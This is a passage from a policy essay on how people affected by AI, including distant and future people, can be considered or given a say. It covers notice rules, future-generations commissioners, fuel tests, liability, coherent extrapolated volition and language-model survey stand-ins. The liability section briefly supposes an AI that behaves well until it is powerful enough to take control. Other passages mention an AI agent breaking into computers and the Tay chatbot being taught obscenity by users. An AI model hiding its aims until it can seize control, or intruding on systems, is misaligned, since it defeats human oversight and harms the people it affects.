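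The lack of a permit requirement is probably the biggest problem. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the American executive order of June 2026 that sets up voluntary access expressly rules out mandatory licensing. If a company needs no approval, there is no point at which a government must take due account of foreign comments.

If the developer's government must give notice only when it thinks serious harm is likely, it can decide that harm is unlikely, as Britain did with Hinkley Point, and give no notice. The finding in that case suggests that requiring notice whenever nobody can rule out serious harm from a major accident would be a better rule. Every country would then get notice of an AI project with even a small chance of causing a global catastrophe, because the project could affect them all.

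The American and Chinese plan covers incidents rather than projects. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests an alert when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. An alert would help where people can still contain the damage, but it would come too late to change how a company designed the agent.

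Advance notice could describe what a company plans to build, which tests the system has passed or failed, and how the company would shut it down. Companies would object that this reveals secrets to rivals, but a notice would not have to include a model's code or training methods. Governments already publish assessments of nuclear power stations while withholding some details that would help a saboteur.

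### Guardians for people who are not yet born

The law can appoint someone to speak for people who do not exist yet and so cannot be notified of decisions that will affect them. Wales has done this since 2016 through its Future Generations Commissioner. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner acts as a guardian of future people's ability to meet their needs.

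The commissioner can advise these bodies, formally review how they make decisions and recommend changes based on that review. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow such a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of reaching the same goal, and it must publish its response. The commissioner can't veto a decision or fine anyone, and has no authority over private companies. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and also lead one of the bodies the commissioner oversees.

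In the best-known success, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against building a relief road for the M4 motorway across protected wetlands near Newport. The Welsh first minister rejected the road in June 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited the cost and the environment, so it is hard to know how much difference Howe made.

The courts have been less helpful. In 2019 campaigners tried to use the 2015 law to challenge a school closure. The judge refused to hear the case and called the law's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The guardian of future people can therefore embarrass a public body that ignores them, but may not be able to get its decision overturned.

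Living voters have more effective ways to complain. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition against the change, and the government later made it easier for councils to restore the old limit on some roads.

More powerful guardians may not last. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could delay a bill by asking for time to assess it. The parliament let the post lapse in 2006, after a single term.

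On Lagerspetz's view of participation, future people who have a guardian get consideration and someone whose job is to complain when it is missing, but they do not get a say. A guardian for AI would need authority over companies, access to their plans and the power to delay a launch. Without those powers, the guardian could only publish objections.

### Tests that cannot see the software

Standards can protect people who will never hear of them. For example, a fuel-economy standard limits the average fuel use of a manufacturer's new cars, which helps a farmer on a flood plain even if nobody has asked her opinion. But the American test does not cover the part of fuel use that self-driving software affects.

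ACEEE's *EPA Can Maximize Fuel Savings of Partially Automated Vehicles* (2021) explains that the test takes place on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. The car has to follow a fixed driving cycle, which prescribes its speed at every moment. This makes the results comparable, but it also removes every choice the software would make on a road. Two cars with the same motor get the same result, even if on the road one brakes gently and the other speeds towards every red light.

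The tests also don't measure the effect of a car's default cruising speed. The city and highway cycles that determine whether a manufacturer meets the standard never go above about 97 km/h, so a carmaker that sets the default to 138 km/h gets the same result as one that sets it to 122 km/h.

ACEEE, a research group that promotes energy efficiency, wanted the EPA to divide automated features into groups and design a test for each group. Carmakers would earn credits for efficient features according to how much drivers actually used them. The credits would have come from an existing "off-cycle" scheme, which rewarded savings that the standard driving tests missed. The new tests could later become compulsory, with penalties for software that wastes fuel.

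The United States has since weakened its rules on fuel economy and car emissions. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for cars, including the off-cycle credits, and opponents challenged the repeal in court. The fuel-economy standards and the fixed test cycles still exist, but carmakers now have much less to lose by doing badly.

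Europe has a promising alternative. New cars there also take a fixed test, but since 2021 they have had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use on the road. Data from the first cars with meters showed that they burned about a fifth more fuel than in the test. Regulators don't yet use the readings to decide whether a carmaker meets its target. If they did, the carmaker would have a reason to care how efficiently its software drives.

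A standard mostly gives outsiders consideration, but the process of writing one can also give them a small say. American agencies normally have to invite comments on a proposed rule, and foreigners may comment too. The agency must answer significant points, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The farmer could send the EPA comments on fuel economy, but she would first have to learn that it had invited them.

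### Carbon prices and road charges

A carbon price works whatever the software does, because it applies to the fuel. In the motorway example, a price of $200 per tonne makes travelling at 122 km/h cheaper for the passenger than travelling at 138 km/h, and no regulator has to examine the car's code.

However, the money goes to the government that collects the tax. A million petrol cars that each travel 15,000 km a year at 122 km/h would burn about 840 million litres a year to overcome air drag, and a tax of 46 cents a litre on that fuel would raise about $386 million. The farmer still suffers from the remaining emissions, and she receives nothing unless the government decides to send some of the money abroad.

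That government can also stop using the price. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using estimates like the EPA's $190 per tonne wherever the law allowed. This followed a change of administration rather than a sudden change in the science. Someone whose interests are only considered can lose that consideration after an election in which she had no vote.

Road charges mainly protect people nearby. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Awad Abdelhalim calculates what Waymo's electric taxis avoid paying in California. The taxis drove 66.7 million miles there in 2025. Petrol SUVs driving a similar distance would have generated over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. The taxis also spent 3.5 million hours between passengers, and parking for that long would have cost $17–27 million.

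A bill in the US House of Representatives includes an annual fee for every electric car. Abdelhalim prefers a charge per mile, because a flat fee is the same for a taxi as for a family car. Waymo's taxis average about 46,700 miles a year, roughly four times as many as a typical Californian driver. A $100 fee would work out to about 0.2 cents a mile for a Waymo taxi and 0.9 cents for the typical driver.

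A mileage charge would also discourage empty driving, but only if it were fairly high. A charge that matched the fuel taxes would be about 4 cents a mile. Waymo's cars drive about 2.8 empty miles per trip, so the company would pay about 11 cents per trip for those miles, which is probably too little to make it park its cars. Matching the lowest estimate for parking would add another 25 cents a mile and bring the charge for the empty miles to about 81 cents per trip.

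Neither charge by itself gives non-users a say. Californians can vote for the legislators who set road charges, so those who live near the empty taxis have some influence over how much the company pays, while people outside California have none.

### Rights under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives rights to people affected by others' use of AI. If an employer uses AI to help reject a job applicant, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator.

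She may have to wait for the explanation. The right covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, and the EU changed the timetable for these in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the main duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been delayed to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Act's transparency rules, which include telling people when they are talking to a machine, took effect on 2 August 2026.

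An explanation helps the applicant challenge her own rejection but does not let her change the program. The Act does even less for people whom AI affects through the climate. It leaves self-driving cars mostly to the EU's separate vehicle rules. It also protects only affected persons in the EU, so a farmer in Bangladesh could not use it even if it gave people rights over the speed of cars.

Some other laws ask organisations to consult the people affected. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe several, including the EU's data-protection law, which requires consultation as part of some risk assessments, though only "where appropriate". They find that such provisions are often soft and vague, and treat participation as a way to manage an organisation's risks. They want groups to have a right to contest an AI system once it is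 in use, with a real chance of changing its design or stopping its use. Such a right would give these groups a say in decisions about AI, whereas most current laws offer something closer to having their interests considered.

### Why liability comes too late

Liability means that someone who causes harm may have to pay for it. It works fairly well for a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, because she knows who hit her and can prove her injuries. New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and let anyone it injures claim compensation, whether or not they bought it. The rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026.

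Climate damage is much harder to trace to one company. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his town. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a German court accepted that large emitters can, in principle, be liable for such harm abroad, but it rejected his claim because a flood was too unlikely to reach his house.

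A legal claim over a car's default speed would recover so little, even if it succeeded, that no lawyer would take the case. Setting a million petrol cars to 138 km/h instead of 122 releases an extra 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over ten years, that is about 0.0002% of everything people have emitted since 1850. The carmaker's share of a $4 million flood defence would therefore be about $9.

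An ASI could cause enormous harm, and there might be nobody left to sue. Compensation cannot bring back the dead or return control to people who have lost it for good. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful beforehand, but this effect is limited because the company cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $820 trillion. The company can't lose more than its whole value, so even a perfect court would threaten it with an expected loss of only $10 billion, about 1/82,000 of the expected harm. Its owners would die too, which gives them another reason to be careful, but only for the sake of themselves and the people they care about.

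In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. He argued that if an AI causes an accident that could have been far worse, courts should make the company pay extra for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and the court finds a one-in-a-million chance that the same failure would have killed everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the extra payment would be $82 billion. A payment that large would give the company a strong reason to prevent such failures, but the court would have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree widely.

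Weil's approach depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, no court would have had a reason to penalise the company. To protect people against such a system, a government would need the power to refuse permission before the launch.

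## Having the AI infer what absent people want

A government with the power to refuse permission for an ASI would still have to decide when to refuse, and many of the people at risk cannot tell it what they want. Some live in villages that no survey reaches, some are infants, and some are not yet born. If a capable enough AI can work out what these people want, perhaps nobody needs to ask them.

People often infer what an absent person would want. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a man who asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the fridge. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that instead, predicting that the man would want it if he knew what was in the fridge.

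### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

The most ambitious version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the starting goal for an ASI. He distinguishes a person's decision from her volition, which is what she would want if she were not making a mistake. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B.

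The AI would start with the wishes of everyone alive. It could add those of animals or future people if humanity turned out to want that. People's wishes would count even if they did not understand AI. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers. Fred could not say how to program an ASI, but he would certainly not want one to turn the solar system into paperclips. The same is true of the girl in Azerbaijan.

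The AI would model each mind in as much detail as it needed, then predict what the person would want if she:

- knew more
- thought faster and more clearly
- were more like the person she wishes she were
- had "grown up farther together" with other people

The third change can reverse a decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, but also that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

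Yudkowsky names three ways such predictions can fail. "Spread" means the AI can't tell which of several things a person would end up wanting. "Muddle" means her wishes contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. If her distant future self would love cheesecake for reasons she can't understand today, the AI shouldn't fill her life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

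### What happens when wishes conflict

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, which is what "coherent" means here. Unlike in a majority vote, the strength of people's preferences would count. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.

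Almost no one would want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, and Arbital's advice is to let them choose their own. Individual choice works well for pizza, but it doesn't settle a self-driving car's default speed, which has to be set even if humanity never agrees on one.

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to answer one big question, what kind of AI or other system humanity would like to have next, and did not expect an ASI to settle car speeds. After answering that question, CEV might replace itself with something quite different. In the same essay, he doubted his rules about agreement because they could make a flawed starting point too hard to replace. If people's wishes proved too chaotic for the AI to predict, it was supposed to stop, visibly and safely.

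A bigger worry is that the prediction might succeed and the result might be horrible. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could then exclude them, or allow people to create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to rule this out by programming in a list of rights, since the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He would let the programmers switch the AI off before it took over, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they could not edit the outcome to suit themselves.

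That safeguard gives one person or a small team a veto over the AI's conclusions about what humanity wants. This is probably better than having no check, but it is a strange feature in a proposal about equality.

### Why Yudkowsky thought it fairer

Yudkowsky thought that programmers had no special right to decide humanity's future. To defend this, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who are building an artificial superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. An American adviser would waste his time telling them to adopt American values. It would be more useful to tell them to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world. The terrorists would give an American programmer the same advice for the same reasons, so Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow it himself.

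Extrapolating everyone's wishes also gives rival groups less to fight over. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's number programmed into it, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. They would agree to this more easily before they saw the answer. In the same way, people with different values could agree to have an AI extrapolate everyone's wishes while nobody knows the result.

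It is less clear that they would stay in agreement. Someone with a very unusual view who is sure that more thought would not change other people's minds can predict that she will lose. The procedure might still be fair to her, but she has less reason to accept it.

The way people's wishes are combined can also go badly wrong. One proposal has the extrapolated people bargain with one another, and if they fail to agree, a person chosen at random decides everything. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99%, the random choice is worth

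0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to hand over the whole future in exchange for being left out of hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to bargain from that starting point.

The entry also says that CEV is much too difficult to be the goal of anyone's first ASI. It recommends building an AI for some limited task first and leaving CEV for later.

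### Language models that stand in for people

Nobody knows how to build CEV, but researchers already use language models for the much simpler task of predicting what people would say in a survey today. They call this silicon sampling. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces it to work by Argyle and colleagues, who gave a language model descriptions of American voters and found that its answers reproduced some patterns in real political surveys.

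To build a stand-in for a farmer, a researcher writes a short description of her, with details such as her country, age, education and income. The researcher then gives the model this description and a survey question, and asks it either to answer as the farmer or to predict her answer. Repeating this for thousands of descriptions produces an artificial survey, which costs far less than interviewing people.

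The most encouraging results come from stand-ins built from detailed information about one person. Park and colleagues (2024) built them for about 1,000 Americans, using long interviews with each. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports that stand-ins built from interviews or surveys of this kind scored 82–86%. To allow for people's own inconsistency, the score is the share of a person's answers that the stand-in matches, divided by the share the person repeats when asked again two weeks later. If she repeats 80% and her stand-in matches 68%, it scores 68 ÷ 80 = 85%.

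This is impressive, but the researchers first had to find each person and interview her at length. Someone who can do that can usually ask her about the decision itself. Predicting the views of people whom nobody has interviewed is harder and more useful.

Wang tested two language models against a large European survey, using 685 people from each of 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Wang also varied how much information one of the models received about each person. When it received only age and sex, its answers were useless for predicting how countries differ. The correlation between predicted and real country averages, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was −0.03 on the typical question. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation between countries. Adding more about the person, such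 as education, income or politics, did not consistently improve the predictions.

The models were much worse at distinguishing between people in the same country. Their predictions of individuals' answers were almost unrelated to what those people had said, and the study was large enough to detect even a very weak relationship. Wang concludes that the country's name leads the model to predict a typical answer, and that other details about the person hardly change this prediction.

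A stand-in can get a group's overall opinion right but predict its members' opinions poorly. Suppose that 60 of 100 villagers want slower cars. A program that assigns that answer to 60 villagers chosen at random, and the opposite answer to the rest, gets the village's total right, but it matches individual villagers' views only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Even for country averages, Wang found that averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate levels than either language model, and ranked the countries about as well. Both models were small ones from 2024, so today's best models might do better. But a designer who wants to use them for this purpose should first show that they do better than this simple average.

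### Whom the stand-ins get wrong

The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Tao and colleagues (2024), whose work Wang reviews, compared language models' answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. When the models weren't told which country to represent, their answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Specifying a country reduced the errors in most cases, but some remained for every country. Within the United States, the answers of models trained on human feedback are closest to those of wealthier, more educated and more liberal people.

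Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they had models predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives. The models did better for people in Western and English-speaking countries. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that most tests have used English-language surveys of Western populations, so researchers know less about how well models predict other people's answers. These tests also usually check totals for groups and ignore individuals.

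A model may also describe minority groups as outsiders see them. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined a group would say than to what its members said, and varied too little within each group. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that replacing real people with such models could reinforce stereotypes.

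Models also have trouble inferring people's views on politics and sensitive subjects. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which an older model, GPT-3.5, exaggerated Americans' hostility across party and racial lines about sevenfold. Another study it cites found that models did worst on socially sensitive topics, where they gave more respectable answers than real people do.

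The farmer in Bangladesh is poor, probably offline, and rarely writes anything that ends up in a model's training data. From a stand-in for her, the carmaker would mostly get what a model associates with the word "Bangladesh". The best reason for using stand-ins is to include people whom surveys miss, but stand-ins for those people are the least reliable and the hardest to check.

CEV would be harder still to check. Researchers can compare a stand-in's answer with what a real person says, but they can't interview the person she would be if she knew more and had thought for longer. The closest available test might be to have the AI predict how members of a citizens' assembly will change their minds, then compare its predictions with their final views. An AI that could not predict the 29-point shift on animal farming should not be trusted with decisions that affect the next thousand years.

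### How a reading method can set the speed of a car

Even if an AI could perfectly predict what absent people want, its designers would still face three choices that Baum says they can't avoid: whose views count, how to read them and how to combine them. He raises this objection against CEV as well as against simpler systems that learn from behaviour.

Baum's best example of the problem of measuring people's views is discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which someone values a gain or loss less for each year she has to wait for it. Baum cites a 2002 review of 41 studies, in which the rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all. Some of this variation arises because the studies covered different things, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how the researchers measured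 people's preferences.

To see what this could do to a car, suppose that a tonne of CO2 does $1,000 of damage, all of it 50 years from now. At a discount rate r, that damage counts today as

1,000 / (1 + r)⁵⁰ dollars

Adding this to the price of fuel in the earlier speed example, for a petrol car whose passenger values her time at $20 an hour, gives the following speeds:

| Discount rate | What $1,000 of damage counts for today | Cheapest speed |
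| --- | --- | --- |
| −6% | About $22,000 | 37 km/h |
| 0% | $1,000 | 93 km/h |
| 3% | $228 | 120 km/h |
| 10% | $9 | 137 km/h |
| Infinite | Nothing | 138 km/h |

The climate science and the value of the passenger's time are the same in every row. The extremes are unlikely, and few people would accept a motorway speed of 37 km/h. But even going from 3% to 10% changes the speed by 17 km/h, and the designer could cause that change by replacing one reasonable questionnaire with another.

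A defender of CEV could say that people give inconsistent answers because they haven't thought enough, and that extrapolation would remove the inconsistency. Baum doubts that the extrapolated answers would be better in any neutral sense. The philosopher David Benatar thought very carefully about whether to have children and concluded that nobody should, which would mean the end of humanity. Baum thinks most people's unexamined opinion is better. The designer must also decide whether to imagine people reflecting alone or in groups, and for how long. Yudkowsky chose groups because he thought other people make us nicer, but Baum points out that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members.

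Benatar's view would probably not prevail under CEV, because the view would need wide agreement and the AI would look carefully for objections. The example still shows that "what she would want if she thought longer" has no single answer until somebody specifies how she would think.

### Combining views by default

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback implicitly applies a rule for combining people's views. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, the method instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons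 they win.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner of a Borda count. In the earlier example with 23 voters, Charge beat Slow by 25 points to 24. Suppose the carmaker adds a fourth option, one kilometre per hour slower than Slow, and everyone ranks it just below Slow. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, Slow now wins by 47 points to 35, though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues worry that training could reward an answer partly because the model phrased it in many ways.

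Systems that learn from whoever talks to them use a cruder rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter, and a small group taught it to be obscene by writing to it repeatedly. Baum notes that giving each person equal influence might have worked better. Baum and Slavkovik point out that combining people's views still requires moral judgement, but moves it to a place where it is often hard to see.

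### Changing the people to change the result

If an AI will do whatever the population wants, anyone who wants a different result can try to change who is in it. In his 2024 paper, Baum imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI research and another that spends it on weapons. The first country builds a powerful AI and, wanting to be fair, has it follow the values of everyone alive. The second country then kills everyone in the first. The AI now follows the values of the survivors, as it was designed to do.

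Past violence has the same effect, even though no one intended it to. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population if others had not killed so many of them. Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, so an AI that counts only people alive now would give both less weight than it might have without those killings.

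People can also change what others think, for example through propaganda or forced assimilation, and designers can ask loaded questions. But Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include education and honest argument, which are usually good. A designer therefore needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. She can't get it from society's combined views, because those views have already been shaped by whichever influence succeeded.

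Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is partly protected against propaganda, because someone who believes a lie would give it up if she knew more. Propaganda should therefore affect her extrapolated wishes less than her present ones. This doesn't remove the incentive to kill people so that their wishes aren't counted. The designer could remove it by fixing the list of people in advance and continuing to count anyone who dies, but she would have to choose a date for the list and learn enough about each person before then.

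### What inference has in its favour

Yudkowsky would agree with much of this. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Elections have the same problem, since somebody had to write the first electoral law. He claims that CEV's starting rule can be imperfect because the AI's first task is to work out whether people would want a better one.

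That is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral procedure. But it does not show that different starting rules would produce the same result, and Yudkowsky admits that they might not. For example, if the first rule leaves out future people, they will be included only if the people it covers care enough to add them.

Another advantage of inference is that, unlike an assembly or election, it doesn't need people to take part. An AI could predict what an infant, a prisoner and a farmer with no telephone want, all at once, and update its predictions every day without taking up any of their time. Any method has to guess what people not yet born will want, but an AI might at least make its guesses explicit enough for others to criticise.

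CEV may not need accurate predictions of individuals either. Yudkowsky suggests it might be enough to know, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. So the finding that stand-ins predict groups better than individuals is less of a problem for CEV than it first appears, although a correlation of 0.52 falls far short of the precision implied by a margin of two percentage points.

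### Fixing the principles in advance

A designer could avoid predicting anyone's views by choosing the AI's principles herself, such as maximising everyone's welfare. Baum thinks this deserves more attention, because designers who consult society have to make difficult ethical choices anyway. Yudkowsky objects that the designer might choose wrongly and leave no way to correct the mistake. According to Arbital, ancient Greeks who had built an ASI might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle.

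The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people could choose principles more fairly by imagining themselves behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will turn out to be. A carmaker's chief engineer, for example, would have to pick a default speed without knowing whether she would own the car or farm the flood plain.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, the group played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had fields full of trees and others had few. The assistant could either help where it would increase the group's total harvest most, usually in the fullest fields, or help the worst-off players.

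Some participants knew which field they had, and others had to choose before finding out. Those who didn't know were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning which field they had, even when changing their choice would have benefited them. Neither their attitude to risk nor their politics explained the difference well.

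The experiment suggests that a veil can produce principles that people still accept once they know how they are affected. Applying those principles to cars is harder. Driving 100 km at 122 km/h instead of 110 gains the passenger 73 cents and costs everyone else 48 cents. Maximising the total would allow the faster speed. Helping the worst off would mean slowing the car for as long as that helped the farmer at all. The players only had to choose whom an assistant should help, so they never had to say how much a better-off person should give up.

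A chooser behind a veil of ignorance can take future people into account without any data about them, because she only has to imagine that she might be one of them. But someone still has to decide which people she should consider.

### Whether a correct prediction gives a person a say

Suppose an AI predicts the farmer's view of car speeds perfectly and counts it equally with everyone else's. If she had held a different view, the AI would have counted that instead, and the result might have changed. This gives her more than she would get from a kind engineer guessing what is good for her. In that sense she has influence, although she may never know it.

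Most people would feel cheated if a government predicted their votes and cancelled the election, even if every prediction were right. They would have lost the chance to hear the campaign and change their minds, to stay at home in protest, or to bargain with a candidate. They would also have no independent way to discover an error. Whoever owned the prediction program could alter it, and voters could challenge the result only with another prediction.

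Yudkowsky wrote that he would like his own choices to play a role in the extrapolation, because this would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed that CEV could work without it. He also hoped that people would eventually become wise enough to vote directly. Until then, he wanted the AI to help without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning.

A perfect prediction of the farmer's view therefore seems closer to considering her than to giving her a say, because she has no control over how anyone uses it. Current stand-ins give her less than that. If a model bases its answer mainly on the name of her country, she could change her mind completely without changing the answer.

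Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary life is stricter than his rule for an ASI. When Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. The same reasons apply to AI developers, whose predictions are still poor. A carmaker that used a stand-in for the farmer could give her a say by showing her the stand-in's answer and letting her overrule it. An infant couldn't correct a stand-in this way, and neither could someone who will be born in 2100.
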